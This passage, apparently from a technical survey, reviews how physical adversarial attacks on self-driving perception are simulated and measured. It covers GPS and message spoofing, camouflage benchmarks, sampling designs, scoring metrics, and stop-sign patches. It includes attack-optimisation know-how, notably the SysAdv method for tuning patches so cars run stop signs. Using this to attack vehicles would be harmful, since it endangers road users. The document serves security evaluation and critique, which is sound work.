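An attack on the position signal can report a position far from the true one. The size of the error largely determines what the test can show. A false position two metres to the side might lead a car across a lane marking, but the car should easily reject a jump of 200 metres by checking it against its speed.

The framework adds errors to the positions that vehicles send to one another. Connected vehicles broadcast their position and speed in short messages, which other vehicles can use to learn about traffic their own sensors can't see. An attacker can send false values or, in a Sybil attack, invent several vehicles at once. The framework creates each invented vehicle as an extra radio sender with its own identity and false position. The paper describes these attacks but reports results only for LiDAR, so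 it doesn't show how much they affect a car.

*Simutack* (Finkenzeller, Mathur and colleagues, 2023) simulates how sensor attacks affect a car's driving. The open-source framework sits between CARLA and the driving software. It groups attacks by what they do to the data, such as changing, inserting or deleting a reading. Jamming the satellite receiver and blocking its messages on the car's internal network have the same effect on the navigation system, so one piece of code can imitate both.

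In one of the three demonstrations, the position updates stop shortly before a bend and the car drives into a wall. In another, a bright light blinds the camera and the car misses a lower speed limit. The software recalculates the position and size of the white area for every frame, since a lamp at the roadside would move across the image as the car approached. The last demonstration uses three connected vehicles driving in a line. The leader changes lanes to avoid a roadblock and tells the others to follow. The second vehicle alters the message, so the third stays in its lane and crashes.

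These crashes are better evidence of how the framework behaves than of how real cars would. The autopilot steers by satellite position and an inertial sensor, and it sets its speed from traffic signs. It has no component for detecting obstacles, so the first car could not have braked for the wall. The reliability of CARLA's sensor data also does not establish that the attack data are trustworthy, though the researchers argue that it does. CARLA produces the normal readings, and the attack data are trustworthy only if the changes made afterwards match those of a real attack.

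A more informative test would forge the position signal of one of the leaderboard agents. A false position, alone or combined with a patch, might defeat the satellite-based rules that helped TCP and NEAT resist steering patches. Anagnostopoulos and colleagues designed their framework for such combined attacks but do not demonstrate one.

### Keeping several simulators on one clock

Tests with vehicle messages usually need other simulators alongside CARLA. SUMO (Simulation of Urban Mobility) moves large numbers of vehicles through a road network, and OMNeT++ simulates the radio messages between them, including delays and weakening signals. Each program has its own clock. If the message simulator were a tenth of a second ahead of CARLA, a car travelling at 30 mph would report a position 1.3 metres from where it appears to the cameras. A defence that checks for false positions could then report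 an attack when there was none.

Anagnostopoulos and colleagues avoid this by having one program control the time, so that no program can start the next interval early. Artery, an extension of OMNeT++ for vehicle communication, acts as the master clock. At each step, it advances itself and SUMO by the same fixed interval. A coordinating program then copies the vehicles' new positions from SUMO to CARLA, or from CARLA to SUMO if CARLA is controlling the traffic. After the positions are copied, Artery sends the vehicles' messages, and the framework then saves the sensor data for that step.

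*OpenCAMS* (Ahmad, Abrar and colleagues, 2025) synchronises SUMO, CARLA and OMNeT++ for research on traffic and safety as well as security. Simutack uses the same three programs, but its paper does not explain how it synchronises their clocks. Another group would have to work this out from the code before it could trust a result that depends on when a message arrived.

A repeatable run needs fixed random seeds as well as a common clock. SUMO can vary how its drivers behave, and OMNeT++ can lose messages at random, so each needs its own seed in the scenario file. The file should also record which program controlled the traffic, because SUMO and CARLA use different rules for following and overtaking, so the same attack could be run in different traffic.

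## Sampling weather, viewpoints and objects

Even when a simulator draws an adversarial texture correctly, the texture's apparent strength depends on the weather and camera position. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) compares published car camouflages in CARLA. The researchers circled a car with a camera at eight elevations and measured average precision (AP), which is close to 100 when a detector reliably finds the car. The table shows the results at five of these elevations for normal paint and two of the camouflages.

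| Texture | 0° | 10° | 30° | 45° | 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal paint | 97.57 | 99.56 | 96.24 | 85.42 | 45.30 |
| FCA | 93.37 | 64.09 | 39.78 | 10.50 | 3.31 |
| RAUCA | 38.67 | 4.97 | 13.81 | 1.66 | 0 |

*FCA* (2021) introduced the first of these camouflages, which covers the whole car and is meant to work from many directions. It made almost no difference when the camera was level with the car, but nearly hid the car from the detector when viewed from 45° above. Testing only one of these angles would therefore make the attack look either very strong or ineffective. At 60° the detector already struggled with normal paint, so the camouflage doesn't fully explain the low score there.

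Low angles matter most for a self-driving car, because a camera 1.5 metres above the road and 10 metres behind another car looks down at the middle of that car at only about 4°. FCA scored 52.56 on average over all eight elevations but 73.48 at 5°, so the average overstates its danger in traffic. Averages over other conditions can mislead in the same way. *R-PGA* (2026) reports results by camera angle but averages them over weather, distance and detector, so a reader can't tell whether a camouflage fails in fog.

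Attackers who want a texture to survive such changes optimise it over many conditions at once, a method called expectation over transformation. If $S(T,c)$ is the detector's confidence that it sees a car with texture $T$ in condition $c$, the attacker looks for

$$\min_T\ \mathbb{E}_{c\sim D}\left[S(T,c)\right]$$

where $D$ is the set of conditions used for tuning. The texture only has to work on average within $D$. Zhou, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *RAUCA*, found that FCA and another leading camouflage failed in fog, so they built $D$ from 16 kinds of weather, combining four heights of the sun with four densities of fog. Their main test used the same 16, and a separate one used 16 that the optimiser had never seen. The second is the better guide to how a painted car would fare, because its owner can't repaint it when the weather changes.

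Some recent attacks still do not model viewpoint explicitly. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026), which presents camouflages made by editing images, lists this among its method's limitations.

### Fixed test sets

One remedy is to test every attack on the same set of views. *Benchmarking the Physical-world Adversarial Robustness of Vehicle Detection* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt at this. Its DCI dataset (Discrete and Continuous Instant-level) has seven continuous scenes, such as a parking lot and a left turn, each shown at noon, at night and at a wet, cloudy sunset. The views include those of a driver, a drone and a monitoring camera. A separate discrete part covers 40 angles and more than 20,000 positions. The researchers took the backgrounds from CARLA and pasted in a car drawn by a second renderer.

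They tested three camouflages on one car model, an Audi e-tron, against three detectors. Overall, a camouflage called ASA lowered AP by 14.51 points, about twice as much as FCA (7.71) or a third, DAS (7.34). Individual scenes look quite different. These are some of the AP scores for one detector, YOLOv3:

| Scene | Normal paint | FCA | ASA | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary B, noon | 99.59 | 91.66 | 50.89 | 96.52 |
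| Stationary B, night | 98.77 | 64.13 | 56.33 | 81.67 |
| Straight Through B, noon | 75.08 | 62.36 | 27.32 | 69.74 |
| Straight Through B, night | 79.77 | 78.25 | 76.52 | 81.77 |
| Turning Left A, noon | 42.15 | 58.70 | 55.76 | 69.58 |

In these rows, results in the same scene varied across weather conditions, although Zhang and colleagues concluded that they were similar. In one scene, ASA lowered detection by 48 points at noon and 3 at night. In another, FCA lowered it far more at night than at noon. In the left turn at noon, all three camouflages made the car easier to detect. The dataset has no random texture for comparison, so it can't separate the effect of the optimised pattern from that of repainting the car.

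*PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) provides a much larger set, covering 23 attacks and 48 detectors. For each attack in the main tests, the researchers rendered 7,200 images in CARLA, one for every combination of three objects, ten weather conditions, two camera elevations, eight directions, five distances and three locations. Every texture appears in the same positions under the same light, so differences in placement or lighting can't favour one attack over another. The benchmark also includes a clean set and a set with random noise on the objects.

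Lian and colleagues tested how much the conditions mattered by removing bad weather, night and long distances. In these easier conditions, a camouflage called ACTIVE lowered the YOLOv7 detector's score from 93 to 41, close to its published result. In the full benchmark, it lowered the score only from 90.6 to 76.2. They take this as evidence that narrow tests overstate how well attacks work. On the PVT detector, however, ACTIVE lowered the score more in the full benchmark (from 82.8 to 35.5) than in the easier conditions (from 89 to 51), so harder conditions can evidently weaken the detector as well as the attack.

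Viewpoint also limits many attacks on pedestrian detection, because they use a flat patch on the front of the clothes, which a camera behind the person never sees. Lian and colleagues therefore extended the patches over the whole surface. With one detector, a pattern called AdvTexture cut the detection rate from 87% to 74% when it covered everything, and to 81% when it covered only the front. This makes the comparison between attacks fairer, but the benchmark then tests a stronger version of each patch than its designers proposed.

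### Choosing 100 of 5,400 combinations

A complete grid is practical when the textures are already finished and only need rendering. It becomes expensive when each combination needs its own attack. In the main ALLUDE experiment, Phute and colleagues optimised a new texture for every combination they tested, using the differentiable renderer connected to Unreal Engine. They varied five things, or factors:

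- ten objects, each in its own scene
- nine conditions: clear noon, dusk and night, and three strengths each of rain and fog
- four optimisers, the algorithms that adjust the texture
- five camera paths: a static frontal view, a static elevated view, a tight orbit, a wide orbit and a flyover
- three detectors: YOLOv11, Faster R-CNN and DETR

This gives $10\times 9\times 4\times 5\times 3 = 5{,}400$ combinations, or cells. The researchers tested 100 of them, 1.85% of the total.

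The cells in the ALLUDE sample were chosen by Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads a small sample evenly over each factor. In a smaller case, three kinds of weather and three camera paths would give nine combinations. A sample of three might be noon with a frontal view, fog with an orbit, and night with a flyover, so that each kind of weather and each path appears once. A purely random draw of three could easily miss fog. In the ALLUDE sample, each object appears in ten cells and each camera path should appear in 20.

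Sampling each factor evenly is enough to estimate main effects, the average change in the result when one factor changes and the others vary. It is a poor way to find interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. Suppose the attack in the small example failed only when fog was combined with an orbit. The cause could be the fog, the orbit or the combination, and the sample isn't enough to tell which.

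The full experiment has the same difficulty on a larger scale. There are 90 pairings of object and weather, so most of them appear about once in 100 cells. Describing all the interactions between two factors would take 251 numbers, far more than can be estimated from 100 results, so Phute and colleagues limit their claims to main effects. If strong interactions exist, however, they can also distort the main effects, because each average depends on which pairings were sampled.

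### What the sample found

The researchers excluded 14 of the 100 cells because the detector missed the object completely even without an attack. The attack succeeded in 40 of the remaining 86 (46.5%), meaning it pushed the detection score, mAP@50, below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score fell by at least 0.10 in 62 of the 86.

The exclusions affect the headline figure less than they affect the comparison between camera paths. If the 14 cells had all counted as failures, the success rate would have been 40%, and if they had all counted as successes, 54%. The published rates for the five paths are 78% for the static elevated view, 65% for the tight orbit, 45% for the wide orbit, 41% for the static frontal view and 20% for the flyover. Assuming 20 cells per path, only one set of counts fits these percentages and the overall totals:

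| Camera path | Cells scored | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Static elevated | 9 | 7 |
| Tight orbit | 20 | 13 |
| Wide orbit | 20 | 9 |
| Static frontal | 17 | 7 |
| Flyover | 20 | 4 |

All 14 excluded cells must therefore have come from the static views, 11 of them from the elevated one. This makes sense, because a static camera that misses an object in one frame will probably miss it in all of them, while a moving camera usually sees it clearly at least once. The exclusion rule removed more than half of the cells for the elevated view, where attacks seemed to work best. Phute and colleagues describe static views as the easiest to attack, but the tight orbit had a higher success rate than the static frontal view.

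To compare the factors, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of success from the object, path, weather, optimiser and detector. They measured how well it fitted with McFadden's pseudo-$R^2$:

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\ln L}{\ln L_0}$$

Here $L$ is the probability of the observed results under the fitted model, and $L_0$ is their probability under a model that treats all cells alike. They then removed one factor at a time and recorded how far $R^2$ fell.

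| Factor | Fall in $R^2$ | $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 22% | 0.002 |
| Camera path | 10% | 0.020 |
| Weather | 4% | 0.84 |
| Optimiser | 2% | 0.51 |
| Detector | under 1% | 0.75 |

The object result is fairly solid as a statistical pattern. The camera-path result is weaker than $p=0.020$ suggests, because the researchers ran five tests. A standard correction multiplies each $p$ value by five, giving 0.01 for the object and 0.10 for the path. The model also had 26 coefficients, fitted to only 40 successes and 46 failures. The researchers added a penalty to stop it fitting noise, but this makes the $p$ values approximate.

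The three factors that weren't significant may still matter, because the experiment averaged fewer than ten scored cells per weather condition and could have missed a substantial effect. Each texture was also tuned and scored in the same weather, so the experiment shows that an attacker can find a working texture for rain or for fog, but not that one texture works in both. The detector comparison is flawed too, because the attacks on Faster R-CNN optimised a different kind of score from those on the other two detectors.

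### From traffic lights to fire hydrants

Success by object ran from every scored cell to none.

| Object | CARLA town | Cells scored | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic light | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Bus | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Bicycle | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Motorcycle | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Bench | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Car | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Parking meter | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Stop sign | 7 | 10 | 3 |
| Pedestrian | 5 | 10 | 1 |
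| Fire hydrant | 2 | 10 | 0 |

Eight or ten cells per object are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. At 95% confidence, eight successes in eight are compatible with a true rate as low as 69%, and no successes in ten with a rate as high as 26%. Chance can't plausibly explain the difference between these two extremes, but most of the objects in between are hard to rank. Even the gap between buses (8 of 10) and stop signs (3 of 10) could be due to chance ($p\approx 0.07$, Fisher's exact test).

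Each object appeared in only one scene, so the traffic light's result may be partly due to its junction in Town 6, and the hydrant's to its pavement in Town 2. Among the five objects in Town 10, the range is narrower, from 40% to 80%. The area the pattern could cover also differed between objects.

Phute and colleagues suggest that detectors recognise hydrants and pedestrians mainly by their outlines, which a surface pattern can't change, and recognise buses, traffic lights and stop signs more by their surfaces. This explanation is plausible for the hydrant but fits less well with the 30% success rate on stop signs. Repainting a hydrant and a traffic light in each other's scenes would be a simple test.

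### Retesting three published camouflages

In a second experiment, the researchers rendered three finished textures, CAMOU, FCA and RAUCA, on an Audi e-tron without further tuning and ran the DETR detector on the images. None of the three had been designed for DETR, so these were transfer attacks. CAMOU, from 2019, is the oldest, and its designers trained a network to imitate the renderer and detector because they had no gradients to work with. A fourth texture, ALLUDE's own, was optimised against DETR from the static elevated view at clear noon. The controls were normal paint and random noise.

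The table gives ten of the 13 conditions. A lower score means a stronger attack.

| Condition | Normal | Random | CAMOU | FCA | RAUCA | ALLUDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear noon | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dusk | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Night | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Light rain | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Light fog | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
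| Heavy fog | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Static frontal, noon | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Flyover, noon | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Tight orbit, noon | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Wide orbit, noon | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.95 |

For the weather tests in the table's first six rows, the camera was in the fixed frontal position according to the paper's text but in the static elevated position according to the table. The table is probably right. It has a separate noon entry for the frontal view with different scores, so the two entries can't describe the same images. The position matters to anyone repeating the test, because FCA scored 1.00 at noon in one static view and 0.53 in the other.

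RAUCA, the strongest of the published camouflages, scored 0.00 in all nine weather conditions, but its mean rose to 0.46 across the other camera paths. Without the static frontal view, the mean for the three moving cameras was 0.54. All the camera paths were tested at clear noon, as in the first row of the table, so the change of view must account for the difference. ALLUDE's texture weakened even more, from 0.00 in the view it was tuned for to between 0.76 and 0.95 with a moving camera.

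### What the random texture shows

At night, every texture except normal paint scored 0.00, including random noise. At dusk, the noise scored 0.10. A score of 0.00 in these conditions is therefore almost no evidence that optimising a camouflage helped, since random noise did about as well. Results at clear noon and in light fog are much more informative, because the noise had no effect there. RAUCA and ALLUDE's texture clearly worked in both, and FCA worked in the fog.

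With the moving cameras, only RAUCA beat the noise on all three paths. FCA beat it on the wide orbit, and ALLUDE did not beat it on any path. CAMOU performed much like the noise in most conditions and worse in heavy fog, where the noise scored 0.00 and CAMOU 1.00.

The effect of a camouflage has two parts, which a random texture $R$ makes it possible to separate. If $M$ is the detection score,

$$M_{\text{clean}}-M_{\text{attack}}=(M_{\text{clean}}-M_R)+(M_R-M_{\text{attack}})$$

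Part of the drop in detection score comes from covering the car with an unusual texture, and the rest comes from the optimisation. In PADetBench's reproduction of earlier results on YOLOv3, the published scores were 86 for the clean car, 67 for the random texture, 60 for CAMOU and 23 for ACTIVE. CAMOU lowered the score by 26 points, but the random texture alone lowered it by 19, so CAMOU's design added only 7. ACTIVE lowered it by 63 points, of which 44 came from its design.

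The random control matters especially for DETR. In the full PADetBench results, random noise alone lowered DETR's score from 63.6 to 11.4, the largest fall among the 48 detectors. Lian and colleagues calculate attack success relative to the score on the clean car, which gives random noise an 82% success rate against DETR. YOLOv8's score fell much less, from 92.9 to 79.1.

The main ALLUDE experiment had no random control. Its textures started as random noise, so some of the 40 successes may have needed little or no optimisation. This is most likely for DETR, which was used in a third of the sample.

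One random texture is also a weak control, since another might score differently. Fine noise blurs into an even grey at a distance, while a camouflage with large patches keeps its contrast. A better control would shuffle the positions of the attack's patches but keep their colours and sizes.

The clean control also has a weakness, because Phute and colleagues used DETR's own detections on the clean car as the ground truth for the retest. If DETR missed the clean car in some night frames, those frames would have had no ground-truth object, and the clean score could still have been 1.00. Researchers can avoid this by taking the ground truth from the car's position in the simulator.

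### Deciding before the run

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by choosing the conditions, controls and exclusions before they see how the attack performs. Exclusions need particular care. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026) defines success in its real-world tests as the share of vehicles detected in normal paint that the detector no longer finds in camouflage. This sensibly excludes cars the detector never found, but it counts only the detections lost after repainting, not those gained. Suppose a detector finds a car in 80% of images whatever its paint, and its misses are independent. It will miss the repainted car in 20% of the images where it found the normal one, so a texture with no effect gets a success rate of 20%. Applying the same rule to a random texture would reveal the problem.

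A workable order for a study of car camouflage would be:

1. State whose camera the claim concerns. For a self-driving car, choose elevations of a few degrees and paths that approach the target as traffic would.
2. List the conditions for tuning the texture separately from those for testing it, and include weather and views in the test that the optimiser never saw.
3. Pick the interactions that matter and test those combinations in full. Nine weather conditions and five camera paths make 45 cells. Sample the remaining factors across them, and put each object in at least two scenes.
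4. Prepare the controls: normal paint and several random textures with the attack's colours, patch sizes and coverage. Keep the scenario file and its seeds the same for all of them.
5. Run the normal paint first and score it against the simulator's ground truth. Apply a written exclusion rule to these results alone, such as leaving out cells where the detector finds the car in fewer than 80% of frames.
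6. Fix the threshold for success as a difference from the random textures, and decide which comparisons are the main ones.
7. Run the attack without retuning it. Publish every cell, the number excluded in each condition, and the success rate with the excluded cells counted both ways.

With five random textures, the 45 cells need 315 renderings, compared with 90 for a study that uses only normal paint and the attack. A group that can't render that many would do better to drop some of the weather conditions than the random textures. A result from three conditions with good controls at least shows whether the optimised pattern had any effect in those conditions.

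## Measuring the effect, from missed detections to driving errors

Good controls can show that an optimised pattern makes a detector miss a stop sign more often. Whether this affects the car depends on where the misses occur, how long they last and how the rest of the software handles them.

### Counting missed detections

The usual component measure is the frame-wise attack success rate. If the detector misses the object in $M$ of $N$ camera frames, the rate is

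$$f_{\text{succ}}=\frac{M}{N}$$

This takes no account of the order of the misses, which matters because a tracker tolerates short gaps. The designers of a stop-sign attack called SIB (Seeing Isn't Believing) therefore proposed scoring the worst stretch of $n$ consecutive frames. With $m_i=1$ if the detector misses the object in frame $i$ and 0 if it doesn't,

$$f_{\text{succ}}^{\max}(n)=\max_k\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=k}^{k+n-1}m_i$$

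Suppose two patches each hide a sign in 60 of 100 frames, a frame-wise rate of 60%. Patch A repeatedly hides it for three frames and then fails for two, while patch B hides it for 60 frames in a row. Over the best 50 consecutive frames, A scores 60% and B scores 100%. A tracker that drops an object after 40 missed frames in a row would lose the sign only with patch B.

The third common measure, mAP@50, also counts false detections. It uses precision, the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall, the share of real objects found. The software ranks the boxes by confidence and averages the precision over the levels of recall, which gives the average precision ($\mathrm{AP}$) for one class of object. The mean over all classes $C$ is

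$$\text{mAP@50}=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\mathrm{AP}_c$$

Researchers compute mAP@50 under attack by applying the same formula to images that contain the attack. For example, a detector might process four frames with one stop sign each, find two of the signs with confidences of 0.9 and 0.7, and report one false sign at 0.8. Precision is 1 at the first correct box and 2/3 at the second, so the average precision is $(1+2/3)/4\approx0.42$. If the patch also produces a false sign at 0.95, precision at both correct boxes is 1/2 and the average precision falls to 0.25, although the detector misses no more signs than before. A lower mAP can therefore come from false objects, which might make a car brake unnecessarily, or from missed objects, which might keep it from braking when it should.

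### When the detector already misses a clean sign

An attack success rate is easy to interpret only if the detector would have found the object without the attack. In 2023, Wang and colleagues reported the figures needed to check this for their most successful attack, RP2 (Robust Physical Perturbation). They filmed printed signs from the road, in nine distance bands between 45 and 4 metres, and ran the YOLOv2 detector on the videos.

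| Distance | Clean sign detected | RP2 sign detected |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% |
| 25–45 m (four bands) | 0% | 0% |

RP2's published success rate of 71.2% is the average share of missed frames over nine distance bands. But the detector never found an ordinary stop sign beyond 20 metres, so five of the nine bands count as successes whatever is on the sign. By the same calculation, an ordinary stop sign has an "attack success rate" of 66.4%. RP2 adds less than five percentage points, all of it within 10 metres. Against the newer YOLOv5 detector, another attack, FTE (Fooling the Eyes), scores 41.0%, compared with 26.0% for the sign without the attack.

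Phute and colleagues chose mAP@50 for this reason, since their detectors missed some objects even without an attack. But changing the measure does not solve the problem by itself. An mAP of 0.2 under attack is a large effect if the clean score was 0.95 and almost none if it was 0.25. A more direct remedy is to subtract the clean miss rate from the attacked one at each distance $d$:

$$\Delta f(d)=f_{\text{attack}}(d)-f_{\text{clean}}(d)$$

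Keeping the distances separate also shows whether the attack works early enough to affect braking. An average over all distances hides this.

### Measuring how the car drove

For stop signs, Shen and colleagues use three driving measures. The stopping rate is the share of runs in which the car stops, even if it has already crossed the line. The violation rate is the share in which it crosses the line, and the violation distance is how far past the line it goes. The distance distinguishes a car that stops 20 centimetres too late from one that never brakes, though both count equally towards the violation rate.

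Collision and lane-departure rates are also shares of runs. Lane deviation instead measures how far the car is from the centre of its lane. If $\mathbf x$ is the car's position, $\mathbf w$ the nearest point on the lane's centre line and $\mathbf n$ a unit vector pointing across the lane,

$$L_{\text{dev}}=\left|(\mathbf x-\mathbf w)\cdot\mathbf n\right|$$

Sahu and colleagues averaged the deviation over each run, and this average could improve even when the driving got worse. When they blurred every fourth camera frame, TransFuser's mean deviation fell from 0.23 to 0.13 metres, but its driving score also fell, from 100 to 18.

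The driving score combines progress along the route with a penalty for infractions. CARLA Leaderboard's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* gives the current definition. For route $i$,

$$DS_i=R_iP_i,\qquad P_i=\frac{1}{1+\sum_j c_jn_j}$$

where $R_i$ is route completion (the percentage of the route's distance that the agent covered), $n_j$ the number of infractions of type $j$ and $c_j$ the coefficient for that type. The overall score is the average over all routes. Version 1.0 instead multiplied a factor $p_j$ for every infraction:

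$$P_i=\prod_j p_j^{\,n_j}$$

| Infraction | Current coefficient $c_j$ | Current $P_i$ after one | Version 1.0 $P_i$ after one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Hitting another vehicle | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Hitting a fixed object | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Running a red light | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The two formulas give about the same penalty for a single infraction but different penalties for repeated ones. After ten collisions with other vehicles, the penalty factor is 0.006 under the old formula and 0.125 under the new one.

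The CARLA Leaderboard changed the formula in March 2025 because teams had found that ending a route early could raise their score. Suppose an agent hits another vehicle once in every tenth of a route. With the old factors, it scores $20\times0.6^2=7.2$ if it stops after 20% of the route and $100\times0.6^{10}=0.6$ if it finishes. With the new formula, it scores 8.3 for stopping early and 12.5 for finishing. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) reports a maximum score of only 6.8 out of 100 under the multiplicative version 2.0. *PlanT 2.0* (2025), a study of weaknesses in driving agents, used a normalised driving score on long routes to avoid the same effect.

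The old formula could therefore make a successful attack look like an improvement. In the example, a patch that stopped the car after 20% of the route would have raised the car's score from 0.6 to 7.2. Scoring rules can also change an agent's score considerably when there is no attack. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) reports that one agent, Hydra-NeXt, scored 65.89 under a protocol that penalised slow driving in the main score and 73.86 under one that measured it separately and relaxed the time limit. A patch that slows a car without stopping it could look harmful under the first protocol and nearly harmless under the second.

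A driving score also doesn't show what went wrong, so a car that barely moves can score almost the same as one that drives dangerously. In tests by Sahu and colleagues, which used the old formula, TransFuser's score fell to 0.26 with the strongest electromagnetic interference on every frame and to 0.13 with every frame blurred. With the interference, the car got stuck about 3 metres into a 1,130-metre route and committed no infractions. With the blur, it covered 65% of the route and incurred a penalty equivalent to about 12 collisions with other vehicles.

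### The stop-sign experiment in PASS

Shen and colleagues used PASS to measure missed detections and driving errors in the same runs. They tested ShapeShifter against Faster R-CNN, RP2 against YOLOv2 and SIB against YOLOv3. Their rebuilt ShapeShifter sign fooled the detector at 12 of 15 test positions, compared with 11 in the original study. Their RP2 sign had a success rate of 66.4%, compared with 63.5% in the original. They could not rebuild the SIB attack, so they sampled missed detections at the published rates.

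The three driving pipelines differed in how they located the sign. One estimated its distance from its size in the image. Another used the car's satellite position to look up the distance to the junction on a map. The third used fusion, combining camera detections with the stop signs recorded on the map.

The simulated car approached a junction on a straight urban road at 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30 mph. The researchers combined these five speeds with three lighting conditions (sunrise, noon and sunset) and three kinds of weather (sunny, cloudy and rainy), for a total of 45 combinations. They averaged the results over ten runs of each configuration.

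RP2 and SIB never made the car cross the line. ShapeShifter succeeded only at 10 mph, when the car failed to stop in every run of the two pipelines without fusion. With the fusion pipeline, the car still stopped, because a sticker can't remove a sign from the map. The table shows results for one of the pipelines without fusion, at noon in sunny weather.

| Attack | Speed | Frames missed within 20 m | Best 50 frames | Violation rate |
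|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShapeShifter | 10 mph | 78.8% | 100% | 100% |
| ShapeShifter | 25 mph | 88.0% | 100% | 0% |
| RP2 | 10 mph | 51.8% | 100% | 0% |
| RP2 | 25 mph | 42.1% | 54.5% | 0% |
| SIB | 10 mph | 57.4% | 100% | 0% |
| SIB | 25 mph | 66.2% | 100% | 0% |

ShapeShifter hid the sign in a larger share of frames at 25 mph than at 10 mph, yet it affected the driving only at 10 mph. The score for the best 50 frames predicted violations no better, since five of the six rows reach 100% and only one has any violations. It counts the frames the detector missed in a stretch but doesn't show where the stretch was. Fifty misses far from the junction do little harm if the detector finds the sign again before the car has to brake.

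The detailed results vary lighting and weather only at 25 mph. At 10 mph they report only a sunny noon, so they do not show whether ShapeShifter's success at that speed would hold in rain or low sun. RP2 hid the sign in only about half the frames within 20 metres, which makes it a weaker attack than the summary of "very high" component success suggests.

### How long the tracker keeps the sign

Shen and colleagues attribute the low violation rate mainly to the tracker. At 20 frames per second, it created a record, or track, of a stop sign after four detections and deleted it after 40 consecutive misses. The planner began braking when the distance to a tracked sign equalled the distance needed to stop at a gentle deceleration of 3.4 m/s². If the tracker deleted the track before the car had stopped, the planner accelerated again.

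At a constant speed $v$, a car covers its last $D$ metres in

$$N=\frac{20D}{v}$$

frames. The last 10 metres take about 45 frames at 10 mph and 18 at 25 mph. If a patch hides the sign only over this distance, the tracker has time to delete it at 10 mph but not at 25 mph, so a track created earlier may survive until the car has stopped.

This calculation overstates the tracker's safety because a braking car takes longer to cover the distance. With the planner's braking included, the last 10 metres take about 58 frames at 10 mph and 49 at 25 mph. Both exceed the 40-frame limit, so the track should expire at 25 mph too, about 0.3 metres before the car comes to rest. However, the car still stopped at 25 mph when ShapeShifter hid the sign in every frame within 10 metres.

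One likely reason is that the stop line comes before the sign. If the gap is 4 metres, a car that is 10 metres from the sign has only 6 metres left before the line. Driving that distance takes about 40 frames at 10 mph and 38 at 25 mph, which only just fits the results. The car's safety at 25 mph may have depended on a few frames, and it might have run the sign if its tracker had a slightly shorter memory.

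The commercial systems tested in 2024 commonly kept a detected sign in memory until the car had passed it, so a car's slow approach to the sign would not help an attacker. As Wang and colleagues point out, the attacker would have to hide the sign at every moment when a detection could store it. If there were 20 such moments and the attack had an independent 90% chance of success at each, the chance of hiding the sign at all 20 would be only about 12% ($0.9^{20}\approx0.12$).

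### Hiding the sign before the car has to brake

The PASS results could mean that altered stop signs are little threat to a complete driving system. They could also mean that the attacks' designers chose the wrong measure, optimising against detectors without considering trackers or braking distances. In a 2023 study, Wang and colleagues tested this by redesigning published attacks.

The researchers fed the detection rates from their filmed signs into a simulated car. In each frame, the software randomly dropped the sign at the miss rate measured for that distance, and the tracker, planner and controllers used the remaining detections. None of the original attacks caused a violation at 25, 30 or 35 mph. SIB failed at 30 mph, for example, because the car needed about 15 metres to stop, and the YOLOv3 detector still found the SIB sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres. The car had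 therefore already registered the sign by the time it had to brake.

The redesign, called SysAdv, makes two changes to how an attacker optimises a patch. Earlier attacks gave every apparent size of the sign the same weight, but an approaching car does not see all sizes equally often. A sign $L$ metres wide at distance $D$ appears $s=FL/D$ pixels wide, where $F$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. At constant speed, the number of frames in which the sign has about that size is proportional to

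$$\frac{1}{s^2}$$

The sign therefore appears at 20 to 40 pixels in ten times as many frames as at 80 to 100 pixels, and SysAdv weights the sizes accordingly.

SysAdv also limits the optimisation to the distances that affect braking, from the shortest stopping distance to the furthest point at which the detector can find a clean sign. A separate simulation with RP2 shows the benefit of a narrower range. A patch optimised for a wide range of sizes hid the sign in 98.6% of frames at 4 to 5 metres but in none at 10 to 15 metres. A patch optimised for small sizes hid it in 6.7% of frames at the shorter distance and 68.3% at the longer one. The wide-range patch was much stronger at close range, but by then it was too late to prevent the car from braking.

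| Attack and detector | Speed | Violations, original | Violations, SysAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

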